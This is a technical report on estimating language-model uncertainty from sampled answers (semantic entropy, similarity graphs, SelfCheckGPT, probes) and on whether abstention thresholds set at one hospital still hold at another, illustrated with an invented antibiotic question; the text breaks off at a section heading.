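# Uncertainty from sampled answers in language models, and whether abstention thresholds hold across hospitals and patient populations

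## What it means to measure uncertainty in a free-text answer and to abstain

Estimating a language model's uncertainty means giving each answer a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The simplest use of this number is abstention, where the system withholds the answer or passes the question to a person if the number exceeds a fixed threshold. Before language models existed, engineers developed both ideas for classifiers, which choose from a short, fixed list of outputs. A classifier's output either matches the recorded answer or doesn't. Free-text answers are harder to check because one correct answer has many possible wordings, somebody has to judge whether a given wording is correct, and in medicine the correct answer can depend on where the patient is.

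A popular family of methods samples several answers to the same question from the same model and checks whether they agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are identical. Disagreement reveals arbitrary errors like this one, but not mistakes that the model repeats every time, such as those learned from faulty training data. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these repeated mistakes from the scope of their method.

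### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model computes, at each step, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The model can then draw the next token at random from those probabilities, and it repeats the process until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. If two runs draw different tokens early on, they can end in different answers.

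Temperature controls how random the draw is. The model produces a raw number z for each token, and the software divides every z by the temperature T before turning the results into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02; at temperature 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order of the options stays the same, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out, but samples disagree much more at higher temperatures. At temperature 0 all the probability falls on the most likely token, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains, so repeated answers should be identical, but in practice they still vary a little. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation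 to servers that process requests in batches. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the rounding errors in the arithmetic.

The best temperature for measuring uncertainty is not settled. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers, and that 0.5 worked best on a set of trivia questions. Farquhar and colleagues later sampled answers at temperature 1, added one at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and reported that the details made little difference. A cut-off applies only to the settings under which it was chosen, because a hospital that changes the temperature also changes the score.

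The probability of a single answer can be computed without sampling others, but it has two problems as a measure of uncertainty. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks with length whether or not the content is doubtful: ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. Averaging over the tokens removes most of this effect, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that the practice has little theoretical justification. Averaging does not fix the second problem, which is that a model can split its probability among different wordings of the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the likeliest wording still has probability 0.5, but the probability of the meaning "Paris" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Methods that add up probability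 over meanings, such as semantic entropy, capture this change.

### From a clinician's question to a decision

A doctor at hospital A types: "My patient is 71, has a lower urinary tract infection and a recorded penicillin allergy. Which antibiotic should I start?" The model's answer is nitrofurantoin. (The case is invented, and so are its numbers.)

The correctness label records whether that answer is right or wrong. Here the hospital's prescribing guideline gives nitrofurantoin as the reference answer, so the label is "right". Research on thousands of questions needs an automatic way to compare answers with references. Common methods are to count the words the two texts share, compare numerical representations of the texts, or ask another language model to judge. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models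 with LM-Polygraph* that word overlap is a weak measure because two sentences that differ only by a "not" share nearly all their words. This weakness is especially serious in prescribing, where an answer that advises against the correct drug could be labelled "right".

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of labelling answers for correctness with human judgements on 450 answers, each marked by four people. Labels from model judges matched the human judgements best. Several of the overlap measures favoured short answers, as do several uncertainty scores, so their apparent agreement about correctness comes from length. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when those overlap measures supplied the labels, but it ranked last when model judges did.

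Random labelling errors pull the measured quality of every score towards guessing. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives the size of this effect for AUROC, a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If each label is wrong with probability p, a true AUROC of A is measured as A(1 − 2p) + p, so with one label in ten wrong, 0.80 appears as 0.74. The paper also shows how much the choice of labelling rule can favour a method. Picking the most favourable rule raised the share of test sets on which semantic entropy ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 33.3%.

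The rules that model judges use to grade answers may not suit clinical practice. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) requires its model judge to mark an answer of the form "X or Y" as incorrect. "Nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim, depending on local resistance" would fail, though many doctors would prefer it to a drug name alone.

A crude but usable uncertainty score is the share of sampled answers that disagree in meaning with the answer given. If 16 of 20 samples recommend nitrofurantoin, however they word it, and four recommend trimethoprim, the score is 0.20. The system answers if the score is at or below a threshold and abstains if it is above. The answer rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of questions the system answers, and the selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

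The table lists ten labelled questions from hospital A, sorted by score, to show how the quantities change together. The last two columns give the result of setting the threshold at each row's score.

| Uncertainty score | Label | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.10 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.15 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.20 (the antibiotic question) | right | 40% | 25% |
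| 0.30 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.45 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.75 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibration set of labelled cases to choose the largest threshold that keeps selective risk at or under a target. For a target of 15%, this rule gives a threshold of 0.50 here, and the system answers seven of the ten questions. For a target of 10%, it gives 0.10, and the system answers only two, because of the wrong answer at 0.15, on which nearly all the samples agreed. A stricter threshold can also increase selective risk, which rises from 14% to 25% when the threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.20. Ten cases are far too few to set a threshold on. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the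 Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) used 500.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

A score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks wrong answers above right ones, whatever its numerical values. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. (A "calibration set" serves to choose a threshold, and choosing one does not make the score calibrated in this sense.)

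Suppose a system gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong, and states 99% confidence in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, since a threshold between the two values removes both errors and nothing else. But its calibration is poor, because the answers marked 95% are never right, and a doctor who sees "95%" beside the wrong drug will probably prescribe it. If the system instead states 80% for all ten, it is perfectly calibrated, since eight in ten are right, but a threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones because all ten have the same score. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, note that neither property implies the other and criticize research on sampled answers for mostly testing discrimination alone.

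Three measures recur in this research.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The table has three wrong and seven right answers, which make 21 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/21, or about 0.71.

The prediction rejection ratio measures how much the remaining answers improve as the most uncertain ones go. It compares the area under the curve of remaining quality with the areas for random and for perfect removal:

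PRR = (area for the score − area for random removal) / (area for perfect removal − area for random removal)

The ratio is 0 for random removal, 1 for perfect removal, and negative for an uncertainty score that does worse than chance. In the table, accuracy averaged over all the steps is 0.813, compared with 0.700 for random removal and 0.935 for perfect removal, so the ratio is 0.48. Not all papers compute the ratio the same way, so comparing values across papers needs care. *ReDAct* (2026), for example, stops once half the answers are removed, which gives 0.45 for the same ten answers.

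Expected calibration error groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For the answers marked 99% and 95%, the error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.20. For the ten answers marked 80%, it is zero.

The probability of one wording can be useful when outputs are very short. Vashurin and colleagues found that it had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters, about the best of any method they tried, but only 0.26 on outputs of more than 210 characters. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks also differed (the shortest outputs include the letters of multiple-choice answers). Still, a reply to a clinician is more like the long outputs.

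Researchers disagree about whether calibration makes sense for free text. Kuhn and colleagues argued in 2023 that it was the wrong test, because it would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which nobody can compute. Lamb and colleagues instead treat each semantic cluster's share of the samples, or of their probability, as the confidence in that meaning, and test whether that confidence is calibrated. This seems reasonable, though it covers only the meanings that appear in the samples. Raw uncertainty scores rank answers well but can confuse users, so Vashurin and colleagues use labelled cases to fit a curve that converts each score into an expected quality, with higher scores giving lower quality. The converted values are readable and keep the answers in the same order.

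Abstention depends first on discrimination, because no threshold can make up for a score that does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A high AUROC is not enough, however. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict threshold depends on the few answers with the lowest uncertainty scores, and a handful of wrong answers among them can make a low selective risk unattainable. Phillips and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between a threshold's target selective risk and its actual selective risk on new questions, which a hospital would want to know.

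### How a second hospital can differ

Hospital B now adopts the system with hospital A's threshold of 0.50. According to Bakman and colleagues, a threshold may miss its target in use because the new cases differ from those in the calibration set or because the scoring method is sensitive to where the threshold falls. Hospitals can differ in at least three ways, and usually differ in more than one.

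Hospital B may have different patients and questions. For example, it may run a transplant unit whose doctors ask about drug interactions that rarely came up at A. The correct answer to a given question is the same at both hospitals, but the mix of questions is different, and the score may work better or worse on the questions that are more common at B. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The rate of wrong answers may also differ at B. Suppose the score separates right from wrong answers equally well on both, but the model gets 30% of A's questions wrong and 40% of B's. AUROC stays the same because it depends on how the scores of wrong answers compare with those of right ones, not on how many there are of each. Selective risk rises because the threshold lets through the same fraction of a larger number of errors. This is label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels.

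The remaining kind is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and correct answer. B's drug list may put fosfomycin first where A's put nitrofurantoin. Its coders may file the same illness under another code, or its doctors may use an abbreviation in another sense. If the model is asked the antibiotic question at B, the text, the twenty samples and the score of 0.20 are the same as at A, but the answer is now labelled "wrong". If the other nine questions in the table keep their labels, selective risk at the threshold of 0.50 doubles from one in seven to two in seven, while the answer rate stays the same. Someone could detect the problem only from labelled cases from B or knowledge of its drug list, not from the scores.

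### What kinds of evidence there are

We can prove what happens to calibration or selective risk under a stated kind of shift, but we can't establish from theory which kind a particular hospital has.

Benchmark experiments use thousands of questions with known answers and are good at showing which scores rank errors best. Most of the questions test general knowledge and have answers of a few words, and many of the models are small. Phillips and colleagues tested models of three to eight billion parameters and warn that larger ones may fail differently. Tests on medical questions and radiology reports are closer to clinical use in subject matter, but an examination question has one agreed answer that doesn't depend on a hospital's drug list.

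Some experiments choose a threshold on one collection of questions and apply it to another. This tests the threshold directly on free text and can show how much its performance changes. The weakness is how different the collections are. Bakman and colleagues went from school arithmetic to trivia, which is not much like going from one hospital to another.

Patient records from several hospitals contain the real differences between those hospitals, at their actual size. But much of the evidence from such records comes from models that predict a category or a risk, such as the chance that a patient will die in hospital. For these models, the record supplies the label, and researchers don't have to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Such studies can show how much hospitals differ and how poorly a threshold set at one hospital can work at another. Applying their results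 to sampled free-text answers requires a further inference.

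## How comparing sampled answers produces an uncertainty score

The share of sampled answers that disagree with the one given is a crude score because it doesn't reflect whether the disagreeing answers agree with each other. Suppose six of ten answers to the antibiotic question recommend nitrofurantoin. The score is 0.40 whether the other four all recommend trimethoprim or each recommend a different drug, although four different drugs look much more like guessing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures how widely probability is spread over different meanings. It is 0.67 when the other four answers agree and 1.23 when they all differ.

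### Computing semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers at temperature 1. For each token, they keep only the 50 most likely candidates, then narrow these to the smallest group whose combined probability reaches 0.9. These limits exclude stray words but also make rare answers less likely to be sampled.

Software then groups the answers by meaning, using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails the other. For example, "nitrofurantoin for five days" entails "nitrofurantoin", but the shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one because it leaves the duration open, so the two belong to different clusters.

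Kuhn and colleagues judge entailment with DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They put the question before each answer because "Paris" alone is not a statement and cannot entail anything. DeBERTa's judgments matched hand labels for 300 generated answers 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues instead prompt GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, with the question and both answers.

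The clustering algorithm takes the answers in order and compares each one with the first member of each existing cluster in turn until it finds a match. An answer that matches nothing starts a new cluster. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the algorithm rarely compares them all. If the first six answers name one drug, the next three name another, and the last names a third, it makes only 12 comparisons.

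The last step is the entropy. Write x for the question, s for one particular wording of an answer and c for a meaning. The probability of a meaning is the sum over all its wordings, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

SE(x) = − Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

In Kuhn and colleagues' example about the capital of France, the entropy is 0.94 when the three answers name three cities. It drops to 0.33 when two of them are wordings of "Paris". (These values use natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat.)

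Nobody can list every wording of every meaning, so in practice the sums run over the sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues' original approximation averages over the clusters C_1, C_2 and so on that the samples reveal, where |C| is the number of clusters:

SE(x) ≈ − (1/|C|) Σ_i log p(C_i | x)

They call this an unbiased estimator, which seems to be a mistake. The formula gives every cluster the same weight, however rare it is. If three meanings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and there are enough samples to find all three, the formula gives 1.34 every time, while the entropy is 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues' later version weights each cluster by its probability:

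SE(x) ≈ − Σ_i P(C_i) log P(C_i), where P(C_i) = p(C_i | x) / Σ_j p(C_j | x)

The division makes the cluster probabilities add up to 1. Without it, their sum could exceed 1, because averaging over tokens to correct for length inflates the probability of each answer.

Many commercial services return text without token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which replaces P(C_i) with the share of the samples that fall in cluster i. Suppose ten answers to the antibiotic question form clusters of six for nitrofurantoin, three for trimethoprim and one for fosfomycin. The discrete semantic entropy is

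− (0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

For ten samples, the score ranges from zero, when all ten agree, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version detected errors about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

### Where the clusters can mislead

Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that agree on everything the user cares about. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The algorithm put the two forms in different clusters and rated the answer unreliable. Prescribing answers are prone to the same problem because some will include a dose and others won't. If three of the six nitrofurantoin answers specified the same dose, the clusters would become 3, 3, 3 and 1,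 and the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31 with no change in the choice of drug.

The order of the samples can also change the entropy. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that entailment judgements are noisy and that, with real answers, A often matches B and B matches C even though A does not match C. If B comes first in such a case, A and C both join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins it, C starts its own cluster, and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du avoid this dependence on order by giving each answer partial membership of several groups.

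Implementations also differ in how strictly they apply the entailment test. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) merge two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, even when "neutral" is the most likely label. The same ten answers can therefore have different entropies under this rule and the one Kuhn and colleagues use. A threshold is specific to the entailment model and merging rule used to set it, as well as to the sampling temperature.

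Even when the clustering is perfect, high entropy doesn't always indicate an error, because some questions have more than one good answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking what year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl (as of 2023). The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that alternates between the two years has high entropy, though neither answer is quite wrong. The same would happen if a model alternated between two antibiotics that a guideline ranks equally.

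Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than any one answer to it. In the example with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, it is 0.90 whether the system shows the doctor nitrofurantoin or fosfomycin. Lin and colleagues call such a score "uncertainty" and reserve "confidence" for a score given to a particular answer. They found that confidence better predicted whether an answer was correct. Systems that use semantic entropy usually avoid pairing the score with an answer from a small cluster by showing one generated at a low temperature, which is likely to come from the largest cluster.

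### What ten samples can miss

A small sample can make a model look more certain than it is. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance that all ten samples contain it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. When that happens, the discrete score is zero, although the true entropy is at least 0.33. The table shows how the chance of unanimous samples depends on the number of samples.

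| How often the model gives the answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The discrete score is also coarse. Ten answers can divide into clusters in only 42 ways, so the score has at most 42 values. The lowest value above zero is 0.33, for a split of nine to one, so moving a threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 does not change which answers are withheld. A hospital that finds too many errors among its zero-score answers cannot use a stricter threshold to remove only some of those answers, because they all have the same score.

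Entropy computed from counts tends to be too low because rare meanings don't appear in the sample. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They treated semantic entropy computed from 100 samples with token probabilities as the true value, and compared it with the discrete score computed from counts in ten samples. The mean squared error was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have up to 15 reference answers, where it ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models. On a general-knowledge set, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.68.

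Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. One of their solutions uses the number of species seen only once. If f of n sampled answers are each alone in their cluster, the samples cover an estimated 1 − f/n of the total probability. With clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this coverage is 0.9. Chao and Shen's 2003 estimator multiplies each cluster's observed share by the coverage and gives extra weight to clusters that a sample could easily have missed, which raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues' variant cut the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. If all ten answers fall in one cluster, the basic correction leaves the entropy at zero, because no answer is alone in its cluster and the estimated coverage is 100%.

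*SENECA* (2026), which presents another estimator for small samples, notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that reducing bias can make the estimate more variable.

Token probabilities can partly make up for a small sample. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start from a prior belief about how probability is divided among meanings and update it with each answer. If the token probabilities of a sampled sentence multiply to 0.7, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.7, so even one sample rules out many possible distributions. Their system keeps sampling until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough, so easy questions take fewer samples than hard ones. It detected errors as well as standard semantic entropy did, with 59% of the samples. The advantage probably shrinks for long answers, because a sentence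 of thirty tokens can have a probability of 0.04 even when its meaning is nearly certain, and such a low bound rules out very little.

The number of samples also affects the threshold. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) applied semantic entropy to formal descriptions of what a program should do. The average entropy rose from 1.44 bits with 5 samples to 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50 (a bit is 0.69 nats). Answers to factual questions usually vary less than these descriptions, so their entropy may level off sooner. Still, a hospital that halves the number of samples to save money shouldn't keep its old threshold.

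### Using degrees of similarity

Clustering forces a yes-or-no decision about every pair of answers. Lin and colleagues instead keep the degree of similarity, such as the probability that one answer entails the other, and treat the answers as points in a network. The strength w_ij of the link between answers i and j is the average of the similarities in the two directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree D_i of an answer is the sum of its links, including its link of 1 to itself. With m answers, the simplest scores are

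Uncertainty of the question = Σ_i (m − D_i) / m²

Confidence in answer i = D_i / m

If links are 1 between answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, the clusters of 6, 3 and 1 give an uncertainty of 0.54. Confidence is 0.6 for nitrofurantoin, 0.3 for trimethoprim and 0.1 for fosfomycin. Unlike semantic entropy, the method can identify fosfomycin as the least supported answer. Links can also take values between 0 and 1, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as similar but not identical.

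Two other scores come from the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. When links are all-or-nothing, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of clusters. Lin and colleagues extend this to graded links by adding up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ, which gives a "number of meanings" that need not be a whole number. For a trivia question whose answer was Pink Floyd, it was slightly above two. The second score, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors as coordinates that place similar answers near each other, and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. It is low when all answers lie close together and high when there are outliers, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

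In Lin and colleagues' tests, the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice among these scores. Word overlap can rate a statement and its negation as similar. Counting answers as similar when they don't contradict each other can group unrelated answers together. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "There's no cure", "because they were" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of these contradict one another, so the score indicated low uncertainty, although most of the answers were poor. Requiring entailment instead gave high uncertainty.

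Kernel language entropy, from Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, combines graded similarity with entropy. Semantic entropy treats "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house". Nikitin and colleagues put the similarities into a matrix called a kernel, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and compute

KLE(x) = − Σ_i λ_i log λ_i

where the λ_i are the kernel's eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated, 0.33 if their similarity is 0.8, and zero if they are identical. If similarity is all or nothing, the clusters of 6, 3 and 1 have eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the result is again 0.90. Semantic entropy is thus a special case.

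Graded similarity isn't always an advantage in medicine, where a small change in wording can mean a very different treatment. An answer that recommends 50 mg of a drug reads much like one that recommends 500 mg, and a kernel that rates them as close will lower the uncertainty when a doctor needs a warning. The method also has settings that someone must choose. For example, one of the kernels that Nikitin and colleagues recommend spreads similarity through the network as heat spreads through a solid, for a "time" t. If t is too large, the entropy drops towards zero after only a few links form.

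All these scores can use the same table of entailment probabilities. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who has computed one score might as well compute the others and combine them. This takes little extra computation once the full table exists, though filling the table takes more entailment checks than the greedy clustering that Kuhn and colleagues use.

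### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

Whole-answer comparison becomes awkward when an answer has several sentences, since two answers can agree on the drug and disagree on the duration. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generate one main answer at temperature 0 and 20 further samples at temperature 1. They then score each sentence of the main answer by how well the samples support it. In one version, an entailment model computes the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, and the score is the average over all N samples:

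S(i) = (1/N) Σ_n P(sample n contradicts sentence i)

Another version uses a language model to check whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of 20 samples get a "yes" for "Treat for five days" and six get a "no", that sentence scores 0.30. The sentence that names the drug may score zero, so a doctor can see that the duration is the doubtful part of the answer.

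A sample may also not address the sentence's claim, for example if it names the drug but gives no duration. The entailment version discards the "neutral" label and divides the probability between entailment and contradiction, which is arbitrary when the sample neither entails nor contradicts the sentence. In the other version, the natural answer to whether the sample supports the sentence is "no", so an omission counts as much as a contradiction. Correct details that the model mentions only occasionally may therefore look unreliable.

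The method also requires many checks. Manakul and colleagues tested it on 238 passages of about eight sentences each, with about 20 checks per sentence, or about 160 per passage. They found that weaker models could not do the yes-or-no check reliably, so each check needs a fairly capable model.

### Grouping answers by their embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) use embeddings to cluster answers without entailment checks. They embed each answer together with its question and apply K-medoids, an algorithm that divides points into K groups, each centred on one of the actual answers. The software tries different values of K, rejects groupings that contain a loose cluster, and prefers those with tight, well-separated clusters.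 They then calculate entropy from token probabilities, as before.

This takes one embedding per answer instead of a comparison for each pair, and anyone can inspect the central answer of each group. The method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, often by a small margin. Tuning it, however, requires labelled questions. Raveendran and colleagues chose the limits on looseness and on the number of clusters that gave the highest AUROC, separately for each model and question set. Standard semantic entropy needs no such tuning. A hospital would have to tune the clustering as well as the threshold, and both might stop working well when the questions change.

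The way the method chooses K also looks risky. As the paper describes it, the algorithm puts all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise tries two or more groups. Ten answers with the same meaning but different wording could therefore have an entropy above zero. This would matter more for a clinical recommendation than for the short answers in Raveendran and colleagues' tests, many of which are a name or a number. Embeddings, like other graded measures, can also rate two statements on the same topic as similar even when they are factually inconsistent. Li and Du warn of this problem and therefore multiply embedding similarity by an entailment score.

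### Using the model's internal numbers

When all the samples agree and only their text is available, the methods so far have no disagreement to measure. In *Semantic Energy* (2025), Ma, Pan and colleagues try to rank unanimous answers using logits, the raw numbers that a model produces for each token before the software turns them into probabilities. Logits of 20, 19 and 18 give three tokens the same probabilities as logits of 5, 4 and 3 (about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09), so the conversion removes the logits' overall level. Ma and colleagues argue that this level carries information, because logits tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

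Their method samples and clusters answers as usual. For each answer in a cluster, it averages the logits of the chosen tokens and reverses the sign. It then adds up these values and divides by the total number of samples n:

U(cluster) = − (1/n) Σ_{answers in cluster} (average logit of the answer's tokens)

A lower Semantic Energy value means less uncertainty. If every answer has an average logit of 20, clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers score −12, −6 and −2, so larger clusters are still rated less uncertain. Two questions with unanimous answers can now receive different scores. Average logits of 20 and 15 give −20 and −15, whereas semantic entropy is zero for both. Ma and colleagues tested two models on Chinese and English trivia. Among questions with a single cluster, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 because all its scores are tied, while Semantic Energy reached between 0.59 and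 0.67, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for a threshold. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that standard training does not fix the size of the logits, so any link with reliability is a by-product of how developers initialise and regularise the model. A threshold set on this scale for one model would therefore probably not work for another.

Probes are designed to avoid the extra computation of sampling several answers. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a simple classifier to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they store the hidden state from one answer, sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy. They then divide the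 questions into "high" and "low" groups at the cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. Training doesn't require known correct answers, so a hospital could use its own unlabelled questions.

Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to a single answer. It can use the hidden state at the last token of the question, so a system could pass a doubtful question to a person without generating an answer. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, probes detected errors less well than full sampling. Because a probe learns to predict semantic entropy, it also reproduces that measure's mistakes. For example, if clustering splits answers by dose, the probe learns to predict that split.

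### What each method needs and costs

Xia and colleagues conclude that the computation these methods require depends mainly on the number of answers generated, because an entailment model is much smaller than the language model that writes the answers. This holds for a small classifier such as DeBERTa, but it is less clear when a large language model judges entailment, since sorting ten answers means checking 45 pairs in both directions, or 90 calls. Running time also depends on hardware. The language model experiments in *SENECA* took between 30 and 35 hours on graphics processors, while the clustering took about three days on an ordinary processor.

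Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough, and Lin and colleagues saw a clear benefit with three. The table lists how many samples the original experiments used, where the papers state it.

| Method | Access to the language model | Answers per question | Further work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 10, plus the one shown | Up to 45 comparisons in both directions | Splits answers over minor details |
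| Discrete semantic entropy | Text only | 10, plus the one shown | The same | Many ties, above all at zero |
| Similarity-graph scores | Text only | 20 | Similarity of every pair | Depends on the similarity measure |
| Kernel language entropy | Text only | 10 | Similarity of every pair | Similar wording can hide a clinical difference |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | 20, plus the one shown | 20 checks per sentence | Can confuse omission with disagreement |
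| Embedding-based clustering | Token probabilities | 10, plus the one shown | One embedding per answer | Needs labelled questions for tuning |
| Semantic Energy | Logits | Several | Clustering | Logits have no fixed scale |
| Semantic entropy probes | Hidden states | 1 | Ten samples per question, in training only | Repeats the mistakes of semantic entropy |

A hospital that buys access to a commercial model often gets only the text of its answers, which rules out half the methods in the table. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can use all of them.

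### Errors that every sample shares

These methods compare sampled answers with each other, not with the facts. Clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers have an entropy of 0.90 whichever of the three drugs is right. If the model recommends the same wrong drug every time, the answers form one cluster, every link in the similarity graph is strong, and SelfCheckGPT finds support for every sentence. The result is a confidently wrong answer, meaning a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score.

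Drawing more samples solves only part of the problem. It can expose an error that the model makes 90% of the time, since 20 samples will all agree only 12% of the time. But if the model gives a wrong answer 99% of the time, the entropy is only 0.06 even with unlimited samples. A correct answer that the model gives 90% of the time has an entropy of at least 0.33, so the wrong answer would be ranked as safer.

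In Ma and colleagues' tests, between 14% and 44% of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single cluster were answered wrongly, depending on the model and the question set. Semantic Energy can rank some of these errors below correct answers, but it relies on a statistical link between logits and errors, and would miss a falsehood that appeared often in the training data. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will report low uncertainty for these errors. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers can learn to spot repeated errors, although theirs performed worse than semantic entropy overall and deteriorated on new kinds of question.

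Some errors that repeat across samples come from the training data, a limitation that Lin and colleagues acknowledge for their scores. Others are specific to a hospital, like the nitrofurantoin error at hospital B, and the samples agree on them just as much.

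## What theory predicts about calibration and about moving a threshold

A threshold would be easy to move between hospitals if the share of samples that agree equalled the chance that their answer is right. A system that answered only when at least 90% of samples agreed would then be wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever its users asked. Developers don't train language models to have this property, and agreement is not by definition a probability of being right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes this point, but also reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and question set.

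### Why agreement can match accuracy

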